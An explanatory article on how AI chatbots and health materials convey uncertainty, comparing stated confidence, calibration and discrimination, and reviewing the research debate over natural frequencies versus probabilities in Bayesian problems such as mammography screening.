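# Natural frequencies and probabilities in how AI systems communicate uncertainty to people

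## From a model's confidence to a reader's belief

Uncertainty communication means telling people, in a form they can use, how likely a claim is to be true or an event is to happen. Doctors, weather forecasters and intelligence analysts have long had to do this, and AI systems now do it too. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write an estimate of how likely its own answer is to be right. Researchers call this estimate verbalized confidence, and it may take the form "70%", "7 in 10" or "probably".

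The question of which of these forms people understand best predates chatbots. Some thirty years ago, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage began comparing ways of presenting medical test results, and a large literature on health risks followed. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) drew on that literature to provide guidance for the leaflets and websites that help patients choose between treatments. The numbers in that work usually came from clinical research, and the open question was how patients would interpret them. A language model produces its own number, which may be badly wrong even if the reader interprets it correctly.

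Both problems now affect many people. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults (49%) use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly one in four use them daily. Much of this use concerns matters where an error can do harm. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 25% of adults use chatbots to work out what is causing a symptom, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Nearly all of those who use chatbots for health call the information at least somewhat helpful, but in an earlier Pew survey, reported by the trade publication Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated the chatbots extremely or very accurate. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 79% of the American AI users surveyed thought it important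 to know when a chatbot is not confident about a health question.

### Four steps from an answer to an action

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot when the last bus leaves. A wrong answer means an hour's walk home. A call to the bus company takes five minutes and settles the matter. How the evening turns out depends on four things in sequence:

1. how often the chatbot's answers to such questions are right;
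2. the confidence the model states;
3. the inferred probability, meaning the probability the traveller holds after reading the answer;
4. what the traveller then does.

Say that 70 in 100 such answers are right, that the model states 70%, and that the traveller believes 70%. Skipping the call then carries a 30% chance of a sixty-minute walk, which averages out at 18 minutes. The call costs five, so the traveller should make it. It stops being worth the trouble only when the chance of error drops below 5 in 60, that is, when the answer is more than about 92% likely to be right. Any one of the four steps can go wrong while the other three work as they should:

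| What fails | Right answers per 100 | Stated confidence | Inferred probability | Action | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 70% | 70% | Calls | 5 minutes |
| The answers | 40 | 40% | 40% | Calls | 5 minutes |
| The stated confidence | 70 | 95% | 95% | Does not call | 18 minutes |
| The reading | 70 | 70% | 95% | Does not call | 18 minutes |
| The action | 70 | 70% | 70% | Does not call | 18 minutes |

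When the answers are poor, good communication limits the damage, but the traveller gains little by asking. The other three failures all leave the traveller stranded and having to walk, so a developer who learned only that travellers were getting stranded could not tell whether to retrain the model, reword its output or give people more help in deciding.

A model's accuracy can fall sharply when conditions change. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models from six laboratories questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 85.2% of the questions correctly when the folder held only relevant documents, but 67.5% when it also held irrelevant ones. The other five models' accuracy fell by between 4 and 13 percentage points, though Sánchez cautions that some of the study's conclusions depend on the grading rule.

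Stated confidence does not always follow accuracy. In a simpler quiz, where models read values off pictures of charts and tables, Sánchez recorded an average stated confidence of about 98% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.3%. A person who saw only "98%" could not have told whether the model was that accurate. Models can also be underconfident, which can lead a traveller to make unnecessary calls. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to fifteen models and found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question.

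Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers with its usual explanations but no confidence figure, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers then measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; guessing would give 50%. The rate was 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities, but only 59% to 60% for the readers' estimates. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all long superseded, so their figures are of historical interest. The result about readers is probably less dated, since newer models write at least as fluently.

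In the same study, Steyvers and colleagues also had the models open their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They then kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a chatbot that expresses its uncertainty accurately. Readers became better at judging how likely the model was to be right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. This is probably because most readers lacked expertise in the subjects and had no other source to consult. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions. Researchers use the term appropriate reliance for accepting an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For that, readers need another source of answers as well as an accurate belief about how likely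 the model is to be right.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

The standard test of the second step is calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence, about 70 of them will be right. Chance will move the count a little, and anything from 61 to 79 would be unremarkable if the questions are unrelated. If only 50 are right, the model is overconfident at that level, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident.

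A calibration check has to cover each level of confidence separately, because errors at different levels can cancel out. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 answers right when it states 70% confidence, and 70 of 100 right when it states 50%. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 60%, although its confidence is off by 20 percentage points at each level.

Calibration is also distinct from accuracy, since a model that is often wrong can be well calibrated if it states suitably low confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored their fifteen models by the squared distance between stated confidence and outcome, where lower is better. They report that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the difference was slight, as both models scored 0.103. The bottom of the ranking is more informative, because five of the fifteen models did worse than a program that guesses at random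 among the four options and always states 25% confidence.

A perfectly calibrated number can still mislead, or at least fail to help. A chatbot that attaches "70%" to every answer and is right on 70 of every 100 is perfectly calibrated, but the traveller still has to call the bus company every time. A second chatbot, equally well calibrated, is also right on 70 of 100, but it gives 50 answers at 98%, of which 49 are right, and 50 at 42%, of which 21 are right. The traveller can skip the call when the chatbot says 98%, which cuts the average time lost per evening from five minutes to about three. The second chatbot has discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, which the first lacks. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates the effect of weak discrimination with a model whose confidence signal was well calibrated. To cut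 its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to discard more than half of its correct ones.

Another difficulty arises when the reader has her own knowledge of the case. A calibrated "70%" is an average, and for a doctor it may mix cases where she already has a firm opinion with cases where she has none. The model might be right 90% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) study this problem in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, partly because earlier work found that people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated numbers than with calibrated ones. They prove that a rational person can make the best possible decisions if the model's confidence is suitably aligned with her own, and that calibrating the model separately at each level of her confidence is sufficient for this alignment.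 Their data from four decision tasks are consistent with this, although four tasks are few for such a comparison.

The probabilities a model shows can also affect how well readers later judge without it. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer, first on their own, then with predictions from a classifier that was right about 94% of the time, then on their own again. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw a corrected, well-calibrated version, and a third saw only its verdicts. Only the first group became better calibrated, with its average calibration error falling from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. A well-calibrated display of a very accurate model consists mostly of numbers near 0% and 100%,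 which novices already overuse. The finding is about what people learn, so it is not a reason to understate confidence to someone who has to act on the answer right away.

### Writing the same uncertainty in different ways

Between the stated confidence and the inferred probability lies the wording. An answer that is 80% likely to be right can come with any of these sentences:

- **Percentage:** "There is a 20% chance that this answer is wrong."
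- **Simple frequency:** "20 in 100 answers like this one are wrong."
- **1-in-X format:** "1 in 5 answers like this one is wrong."
- **Verbal probability:** "This answer is probably right."

The first three are arithmetically equal, but the percentage here is a single-event probability, which concerns one answer and mentions no group. A frequency has to count over a group, here "answers like this one". That group is the reference class, and people can disagree about what belongs in it. A percentage can also name a group ("20% of answers like this one are wrong"), and Trevena and colleagues consider naming the group more important than choosing between percentages and simple frequencies. An experiment that compares the first sentence with the second therefore changes both the number format and whether a group is named. Trevena and colleagues accept either format for a single probability but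 advise against "1 in X" for any purpose.

A simple frequency can also report a track record, as in "80 of the last 100 answers to questions like this were right". The wording is similar to that of the estimate above, but this figure comes from counting actual answers.

Words are the least precise of the four. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. This imprecision is useful when nobody has an exact figure. But listeners tend to hear "70%" as a round figure and "72%" as a measurement, so a chatbot that writes "72%" may suggest precision it has no basis for.

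### Users and overseers

The traveller is a user, who has one answer and must decide what to do about it. An overseer is responsible for checking an AI system's work, or the alarms that monitoring software raises about it, and usually has a lot to check. Sánchez's examples are a portfolio manager who buys a security for a pension fund and a military lawyer who clears a list of targets. A model may have assembled the case, but the person who signs is accountable for it. Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, reports that Americans are generally open to AI handling medical tasks but largely want human oversight.

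The traveller can skip the call if the model gives a calibrated "95%". But an overseer with 1,000 answers, each at 95%, should expect about 50 errors and cannot tell from the figure which answers are wrong.

Alarms pose a harder problem because the chance that an alarm is right depends on how many bad outputs the monitor catches, how common bad outputs are, and how often it flags good ones. Knowing that a monitor catches 90% of bad outputs therefore isn't enough to conclude that an alarm is 90% likely to be right. A percentage or a simple frequency can express the final probability once somebody has worked it out by combining these facts about the same set of cases. Natural frequencies in the strict sense help with that calculation. They are counts of cases where two things hold together, such as the 8 women in 1,000 who have cancer and test positive.

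## What natural frequencies are and why they simplify inference

A mammogram, the X-ray test for breast cancer, misses some cancers and comes back positive for some healthy women. A woman with a positive result therefore needs to know its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave their participants three facts about 40-year-old women who attend routine screening:

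- The probability that such a woman has breast cancer is 1%. This is the base rate, meaning how common the disease is before any test.
- If she has breast cancer, the probability of a positive mammogram is 80%. Doctors call this the sensitivity of the test.
- If she does not have breast cancer, the probability of a positive mammogram is 9.6%. This is the false-positive rate.

The problem is adapted from a 1982 study by Eddy, in which 95 of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive test between 70% and 80%. The right answer is 7.8%. The physicians' figure is close to the test's sensitivity, the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive, but the physicians were asked for the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

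### The same problem with probabilities and with counts

With probabilities, the solution needs Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If P(A | B) stands for the probability of A given B, the rule reads:

P(cancer | positive) = [P(cancer) × P(positive | cancer)] ÷ [P(cancer) × P(positive | cancer) + P(no cancer) × P(positive | no cancer)]

The expression before the division sign is the share of all screened women who have cancer and test positive. The one after it adds the women who test positive without having cancer, so it is the share of all screened women who test positive. With the numbers filled in:

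(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ [(0.01 × 0.80) + (0.99 × 0.096)] = 0.008 ÷ 0.103 ≈ 0.078

In an imagined group of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without it, 95 test positive.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Negative test | 2 | 895 | 897 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Altogether 103 women test positive and 8 of them have cancer, so the answer is 8/103, or about 7.8%.

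Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, defines natural frequencies as joint frequencies of two events. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) used the name "frequency format" and defined it by how the counts are collected. Their example is an old physician in a society without writing, who has seen 1,000 people in her lifetime. Ten had a certain disease, and 8 of those 10 showed a certain symptom, as did 95 of the other 990. The 8 and the 95 are natural frequencies. She took cases as they came, without deciding in advance how many sick and healthy people to include, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call natural sampling. A printed summary of the counts works just as well for a reader who hasn't seen the cases.

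Other researchers kept taking "frequency format" to mean frequencies of any kind, so Gigerenzer and Hoffrage switched to "natural frequencies", but the confusion continued. In 2011 a Cochrane review concluded that people understand natural frequencies better than probabilities, while an article in *Annals of Internal Medicine* concluded that natural frequencies are not the best format for the benefits and harms of treatment. Gigerenzer traced the contradiction to the definition. The *Annals* study had tested simple frequencies, such as "20 in every 1,000 people who took the drug had diarrhoea", which involve no second event.

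### Rescaled frequencies

"8 of 10" is more useful here than "800 of 1,000", although the fractions are equal. Suppose a leaflet says that 10 in 1,000 women have breast cancer, that 800 in 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and that 96 in 1,000 women without cancer test positive. A reader who treats these numbers like the earlier counts will divide 800 by 800 + 96 and get 89%, more than eleven times the true figure. This is wrong because each "1,000" refers to a different group, and among the women who attend screening, those without cancer outnumber those with it by 99 to 1. To correct the calculation, the reader has to go back to Bayes' rule and multiply 800 by 0.01 and 96 by 0.99, which gives the earlier counts of 8 and 95.

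Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), in *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*, call such numbers normalised frequencies. Setting both groups to the same size removes the base rate, so the reader must multiply it back in. An easy way to check for this is to add up the numbers. The four natural frequencies in the table (8, 2, 95 and 895) add up to the original 1,000 women, while the corresponding percentages (80%, 20%, 9.6% and 90.4%) add up to 200% because they describe two separate groups.

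Genuine counts can also lack the base rate. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 women with cancer and 1,000 without, and 800 of the first group and 96 of the second test positive. These counts have not been rescaled, but they contain no information about how common cancer is in the population, because the researchers chose the proportion of women with cancer. Naming a group doesn't supply the base rate either, so a reader who learns that "80% of women with breast cancer test positive" still has to apply Bayes' rule in full.

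Gigerenzer and Hoffrage describe a counselling session in which a man at low risk of HIV asked what a positive test would mean. The counsellor had told him that about 0.1% of men like him were infected, and that the test gave the right result for 99.9% of infected people and 99.9% of uninfected people. The counsellor answered that the chance of infection after a positive test was also 99.9%. But out of 1,000 such men, 1 is infected and will almost certainly test positive, and about 1 of the 999 others will test positive too, so the chance that a man who tests positive is infected is about 1 in 2.

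### Why counts might be easier

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's case for natural frequencies rests on three premises, and one can accept some of them without the rest.

One reason natural frequencies simplify inference is that they leave the reader less arithmetic. From the three percentages, a reader must subtract the base rate from 100%, multiply twice, add and divide, all with decimals. From the counts, she adds 8 and 95 and divides 8 by the total, using whole numbers. Whoever prepared the counts has already done the multiplications, so percentages can be made easier in the same way. If a reader learns that 10.3% of women test positive and that 0.8% have cancer and test positive, she needs only one division. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage predicted in 1995 that people would do better with this version than with the usual three percentages, and they did.

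Another premise is that the counts show which group is part of which. The 8 women with cancer are among the 103 who test positive, and the task is to find what fraction of the 103 they make up. These counts already reflect the base rate, so neglecting it, which psychologists usually treat as an error, is harmless with natural frequencies. The old physician can forget that only 10 of her 1,000 patients had the disease, as long as she remembers how many people with the symptom had it and how many did not.

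The remaining premise is that evolution shaped the mind to reason from experienced counts. Animals and early humans met events one at a time, and those that kept track of how often food turned up in a given place would have done well. Bumblebees, ducks, rats and ants all respond to changes in such frequencies. Percentages became a common notation only in the 19th century. If the premise is right, people who fail with percentages may still be able to reason correctly, much as someone who cannot do long division in Roman numerals may manage it easily in Arabic ones.

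This evolutionary premise has drawn most of the criticism. *Base-rate respect*, a 2007 review by Barbey and Sloman published with replies from other researchers, cites evidence that people are poor at the tallying the premise assumes. Participants in an experiment by Gluck and Bower diagnosed 250 imaginary patients one by one and learned after each whether they were right. When they later estimated how often each symptom went with each disease, their estimates depended on how informative the symptom seemed, not on how common the diseases had been. Beaman and McCloy answered that people in such studies have to report knowledge they picked up incidentally, which is a hard test of whether they have it. Kleiter, whose mathematics of natural sampling Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had used, objected that its conditions, such as complete data and random sampling, seldom hold in nature.

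The other two premises still hold despite these objections. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage wrote in their 2007 reply that they had derived their predictions from the arithmetic alone, and that nobody could derive them from the evolutionary argument. Even if people have an inborn talent for tracking events, that would not guarantee that they understand "8 of 1,000" when they read it.

### The nested-sets account

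Sloman and several other psychologists agree that natural frequencies help, but think they do so only by making part-whole relations visible. In their view, people who get the mammography problem wrong are answering by association. They associate a positive mammogram with cancer, so they give a high number. When a display clearly shows that one set of cases lies inside another, people switch to reasoning about sets, which they do fairly well. Counts can show this, but percentages, nested circles or careful wording should work too.

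One of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's participants made the switch without using counts. He had never learned Bayes' rule, but he invented a way to picture it. Given a problem in percentages, he drew a beam to represent all possible cases and cut it into parts. For the mammography problem, a one-metre beam would have 10 millimetres for women with cancer, 8 of them marked positive, and 990 millimetres for women without cancer, 95 of them marked positive. The probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is the 8 millimetres divided by all 103 marked.

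To separate the two accounts, an experiment has to present either the subsets or the counts without the other. Macchi did both in 2000, with groups of 30, and found that dividing the cases into the parts needed for the answer made a large difference, while the number format made very little. With the cases divided this way, 40% of participants solved the frequency version, and 33% and 36% solved two probability versions. Without that division, 3% solved the problem with frequencies and 6% with probabilities.

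*Frequency illusions and other fallacies* (Sloman, Over and colleagues, 2003) used a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 Americans and a test that always detects it but also gives a positive result for 50 in 1,000 healthy people. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is about 1 in 51, or 2%. When the problem was worded in terms of one person's chances, 20% of participants answered correctly, compared with 51% when it was worded in frequencies. A third version still used chances but described the test more fully and asked about "a person found to have a positive result" in a random sample, and 48% answered correctly. Because the disease is so rare, the number of false positives per 1,000 people in the whole population is also almost exactly 50, so no version required any real multiplication. Easier arithmetic therefore cannot explain the gap between 20% and 48%, which favours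 the nested-sets account. It is harder to tell whether counts help further, because with fewer than 50 people in each group, a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points could easily go undetected.

The wording of the question also matters. Girotto and Gonzalez told French undergraduates that a person had "4 chances out of 100" of being infected, that 3 of those 4 chances went with a positive test, and that 12 of the other 96 did too. The chance that a person who tests positive is infected is therefore 3 out of 15. When students were asked for this answer in one step, 8% got it right, compared with 43% when they were asked first for the chances of a positive test and then for how many of those went with infection. With frequencies the figures were 18% and 58%, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the formats. Many earlier experiments had paired frequencies with the easier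 kind of question, so part of the apparent benefit of frequencies may have come from the question.

Neace, Michaud and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?*, looked for the same effect in a task that does not involve Bayes' rule. Participants read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and judged how likely she was to be a bank teller, a feminist, or both. Many people rate "both" as more likely than "bank teller", which is impossible. Earlier studies had found that frequencies reduce this error, but only their frequency versions mentioned a group of "100 women who are like Linda". Neace and colleagues mentioned the group in every version. In their first experiment, 56% of participants made the error when they gave percentages and 57% when they gave counts. In the second, 71% made it with percentages and only 33% with counts.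 The second experiment used a new answer sheet for counts, with "___ out of ___" for each statement. This layout may have made the group more prominent, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that naming the group is enough to reduce the error.

### The replies

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied to Barbey and Sloman that the nested-sets account only restates their own, since the formula 8 ÷ (8 + 95) already divides a part by a whole. They had never claimed that all frequencies would help, and they had predicted that normalised frequencies, the kind that failed in Macchi's study, would not. The numbers given as "chances", 3 out of 4 and 12 out of 96, are those one would get by counting 100 people, and the advantage disappears when they are written as 0.75 and 0.125.

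This answers the charge that the experiments refute them. But if a statement about one person's chances works as well as a count of people, then experience of counting is not what makes the format easy. Barbey and Sloman made this point in their response, and added that including "chances" makes the two accounts hard to tell apart.

Other evidence suggests that counting does help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 experiments included the percentages that need only one division (0.8% and 10.3%). Across 15 problems, 28% of answers were correct with these percentages, compared with 50% with the matching counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage later cited this result against Lewis and Keren, who had argued that the benefit comes from reporting the two events jointly. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of counting, because the percentages came with decimals and a question about one woman,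 while the counts came with whole numbers and a question about a group.

Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, rely on a neater test, in which Brase gave people problems worded in "chances" and then asked how they had thought about the numbers. Those who had interpreted them as frequencies did better than those who had interpreted them as probabilities, although both groups had read the same text and needed the same arithmetic. Brase and Hill regard this result as decisive, but the participants chose their own interpretation, so those who thought in frequencies may already have been better at such problems.

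Brase's work with pictures avoids this weakness because he chose which picture accompanied the text. Rows of small icons, which a reader can count, helped far more than overlapping circles, which show only that one set lies inside another. Circles containing dots fell in between. A defender of nested sets could reply that icons show the sizes of the subsets more exactly. Sloman and colleagues had also found that circles raised success to 48% on a problem stated in ordinary probabilities, so circles can be enough for some readers.

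Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014), in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, explain most of these results without taking either side. They propose that success depends on how many mental steps the solution takes and on whether the data and the question come in the same form. In their studies, counts had an advantage only when one step was enough and the question also asked for a count. But when the question concerned a group of a different size from the one in the data, people did better if asked for a probability. For example, a clinic that knows that 8 of 103 positive results are correct has to convert that count into a rate before it can estimate how many of its next 40 positive results will be correct.

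Rates are also better for some comparisons. Barbey and Sloman give the example of a symptom found in 640 of 800 patients with a disease and 160 of 200 without it. The symptom is useless as evidence because 80% of both groups have it, but the counts make it look like a strong sign of the disease until they are converted to percentages.

The evidence as a whole supports the view that natural frequencies help because they simplify the arithmetic and make the subsets visible. Counts plausibly help in other ways too, but the experiments that suggest this leave other explanations open. The evolutionary explanation may be true, but the choice of format does not depend on it.

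### What this means for an AI system

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her positive mammogram. As Gigerenzer notes, it makes no difference to a computer program whether its input is conditional probabilities or natural frequencies, so the chatbot can work out 7.8% either way. It still has to decide what to show her, and the two accounts agree on part of that decision:

| What the chatbot shows | If counting has a special status | If visible subsets do the work |
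|---|---|---|
| 8 and 95 of the same 1,000 women | Best format | Good, like any clear display of the subsets |
| 0.8% and 9.5% of all women screened | Better than the usual three percentages, worse than counts | As good as counts, if the wording makes the parts clear |
| 800 in 1,000 and 96 in 1,000 | Little or no help | Little or no help |
| A diagram | Countable icons work better than circles | Either works if it shows the subsets |

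Both accounts support using joint counts from a single group and avoiding rescaled counts. Their disagreement matters mainly when whole-number counts are inconvenient, such as when a condition is so rare that the group would have to include millions of people.

Counts also let the woman see why the figure is so low, which the 7.8% alone does not. She may have heard that the test detects 80% of cancers, and the 95 false positives explain how both percentages can be true. She can also check whether the group matches her situation. If she was tested because she had found a lump, a table of women at routine screening does not describe her case.

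The chatbot would then have to recalculate the whole table, because every count depends on the base rate. Lewis and Keren argued that this was a reason to prefer probabilities, since one need only replace the base rate for a new group of women and can keep the other two figures. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that the other figures often change as well. Younger women have fewer breast cancers, and mammograms detect a smaller share of those cancers. A chatbot that updated only the base rate could therefore produce an inaccurate table that looked exact.

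When a chatbot states its confidence in an answer, the reader has no numbers to combine and no subset to find. Saying "7 in 10" instead of "70%" therefore saves no steps, and the visible part-whole relation doesn't help. The only argument here that would favour "7 in 10" is that minds are adapted to counts, and that premise has the weakest support.

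## How much natural frequencies improve people's answers

A hemoccult test looks for hidden blood in the stool, which may be a sign of bowel cancer. About 0.3% of the people who take it have the disease. The test detects 50% of those cancers and is also positive for 3% of people without cancer. When 24 experienced physicians used these percentages to work out the chance that a patient with a positive result has cancer, their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. Only one gave the right answer, about 5%. Another 24 physicians received the same facts as natural frequencies: 30 of 10,000 people have bowel cancer, 15 of those 30 test positive, and so do 300 of the 9,970 others. Sixteen of these physicians gave the right answer, 15 out of 315.

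Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (2004) describe the whole study in *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*. An interviewer visited 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf, who had practised for 14 years on average, and gave each of them four diagnostic problems, two with percentages and two with natural frequencies. An answer counted as correct only if it came within 5 percentage points of the right figure and the physician's notes or explanations showed sound reasoning. The physicians answered 10% of the problems correctly with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. Every physician worked in both formats, so the gap cannot be due to one group being better at such problems.

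One of the 48, the 59-year-old director of a university clinic, added the mammography test's false-positive rate to its sensitivity and concluded that a woman with a positive result had a 90% chance of cancer. He solved both of the problems that used counts.

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave four problems to 96 medical students and interns, who answered 18% correctly with percentages and 57% with natural frequencies. Having heard of Bayes' rule made almost no difference with percentages, as students who knew of it answered 19% correctly and the others 17%.

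The format also changed which mistakes physicians made. With percentages, those who went wrong often reported the test's sensitivity or subtracted the false-positive rate from it, and both methods usually give a high number. With counts, they most often reported how common the disease is, which gives a low number. Most positive results for a rare disease are false alarms, so the low answers were closer to the truth. Answers from wrong methods were off by an average of 29 percentage points with counts and 51 with percentages.

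### The evidence from 35 papers

A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, reprinted in *On the Significance of Information* (Jacobs, 2021), statistically combined the results of 35 papers, with 9,611 participants in total, that compared natural frequencies with conditional probabilities. McDowell and Jacobs estimate that 4% of people solve a problem stated in probabilities and 24% solve one stated in natural frequencies. The odds of success (right answers divided by wrong ones) are about seven times as high with natural frequencies (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 11.6).

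The 4% and 24% are predictions for the simplest kind of study, in which people without relevant expertise solve a single problem without a diagram, though later papers often quote them as averages. The observed success rates with natural frequencies ranged from 2% to 90%, with a median of 40%, so the physicians' 46% is ordinary. With probabilities, they ranged from 1% to 81%, with a median below 10%.

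Adding a diagram helped about as much as switching from probabilities to natural frequencies. It raised the estimated share of correct answers by 22 percentage points for probabilities and 23 for natural frequencies. The estimate was 26% for probabilities with a diagram, 24% for natural frequencies without one, and 47% for natural frequencies with one. McDowell and Jacobs tested twelve such features of the studies, but large differences between results remained unexplained. They also found slight signs of selective publication, though of a kind that would make their estimates too low.

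### Why most people still fail

Even with natural frequencies, about three in four people get the plain version wrong. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) studied how people go wrong. They gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them future mathematics teachers, one problem in each format and asked them to write down their calculations. The natural-frequency problem asked for a "proportion", so students could answer with either a count or a percentage.

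In 49% of the problems that came with counts, the students calculated with probabilities anyway. They seldom did the reverse: only 18% of the probability problems led to a calculation with counts. Success depended far more on how they calculated than on what they had read:

| Format of the problem | Correct when calculated with counts | Correct when calculated with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | 61% | 9% |
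| Probabilities | 53% | 13% |

By these figures, students who had abandoned the counts gave about two-thirds of the wrong answers to the natural-frequency problems. Weber and colleagues attribute this choice to habit, since German schools teach calculation with probabilities for years and a well-practised method can keep people from noticing an easier one.

The students chose their own methods, so those who kept the counts may have understood the problem better. Mathematical ability, at least, does not explain the choice. Students training to teach at the most academic type of German school got 50% of the problems right, compared with 21% for the other students, but the two groups used counts about equally often.

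A school habit is a less likely explanation for people who have done no mathematics for years. Some of them may be unable to tell from the text which number belongs to which group. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, tested this in seven experiments with 4,909 adults. The usual text of one problem stated that some people without diabetes get a positive genetic test result, then gave the number as "4,950 out of every 9,900 such people". The improved text began "In addition to those 95 people", which links the false positives to the true positives in the previous sentence and hints that the reader should add the two.

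In the first experiment, 3% of participants solved the problem with percentages, 1% with counts in the usual wording and 11% with counts in the improved wording. Across the seven experiments, success rates were at most 4% with the usual wording and between 10% and 28% with the improved wording. Arithmetic was probably not the main obstacle, because 87% of the participants in one experiment solved an arithmetic problem.

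The comparison with percentages is not quite fair, because Sirota and colleagues improved the wording of the counts but not of the percentages. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by using the improved wording for both natural frequencies and rescaled ones, which leave out the base rate. In that experiment, 23% of answers were correct with natural frequencies and 4% with rescaled ones. Good wording therefore cannot make up for the wrong kind of count, but natural frequencies may not help the general public if the text is confusing.

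### The dispute over public understanding

Low success rates may not matter much if people's wrong answers still lead to sensible decisions. In 2009, Galesic, Gigerenzer and Straubinger reported that about half of their participants from the general public, including older people and people who were poor with numbers, made accurate estimates with natural frequencies. The correct answers to the two problems were about 1%, and the researchers counted any estimate below 5% as accurate because it would be good enough for a health decision.

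Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues argue in *Natural frequencies do not foster public understanding of medical test results* (2016) that this scoring created the benefit. They gave the same two problems to 160 Americans recruited online. One concerned a scan that measures a fold of skin on a fetus's neck as a sign of Down syndrome. Of 10,000 pregnant women, 15 carry an affected child, and 12 of those 15 test positive, as do 799 of the others. The chance that a woman who tests positive carries an affected child is therefore 12 out of 811, or 1.5%. With the 5% rule, 62% of participants passed with counts and 15% with percentages, much as in the original study. But when Pighin and colleagues accepted only exact answers, almost nobody passed in either format. Many of the participants who read counts had repeated the base rate, "15 out of 10,000", which is below 5%.

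In a second study, with 104 new participants, Pighin and colleagues chose a test for which this mistake leads to the wrong conclusion. Chorionic villus sampling, which examines tissue from the placenta, detects all 15 affected pregnancies in 10,000 and gives only 10 false positives. A positive result is therefore correct in 15 of 25 cases, or 60%. Pighin and colleagues measured understanding by whether people put the chance of Down syndrome above 50%. Only 20% of those given counts did so, compared with 71% of those given percentages.

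| Test | Right answer | Answers that pass | Passed with natural frequencies | Passed with percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck fold | 1.5% | Below 5% | 62% | 15% |
| Neck fold | 1.5% | Exact | 2% | 0% |
| Placenta tissue | 60% | Above 50% | 20% | 71% |
| Placenta tissue | 60% | Exact | 16% | 6% |

McDowell, Galesic and Gigerenzer (2018), in *Natural Frequencies Do Foster Public Understanding of Medical Tests*, replied that the 50% rule gives credit for known errors, such as looking only at the test's sensitivity. The most common mistake with percentages in the second study supports them. People subtracted the false-positive rate of 0.1% from the sensitivity of 100% and got 99.9%. The 50% rule accepts this answer, which implies that a positive result is nearly certain to be right, although 10 of 25 positive results are wrong. McDowell and colleagues also applied the rule to 21 other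 problems, and in 19 of them the results did not support Pighin's conclusion. When they measured how far estimates were from the right answer, natural frequencies again did better.

Each side has shown that the other's scoring can reward bad reasoning. Wrong answers tend to be too low with counts and too high with percentages, so the 5% rule favours counts and the 50% rule favours percentages. Measuring the distance from the right answer can also reward bad reasoning. In the first experiment by Sirota and colleagues, the typical estimate was off by 53 percentage points with percentages and by about 1 point with counts in the usual wording, but only 1% of the people who read those counts solved the problem. Most of the close answers were the base rate of 1% (100 out of 10,000), which was near the right answer of 1.9%.

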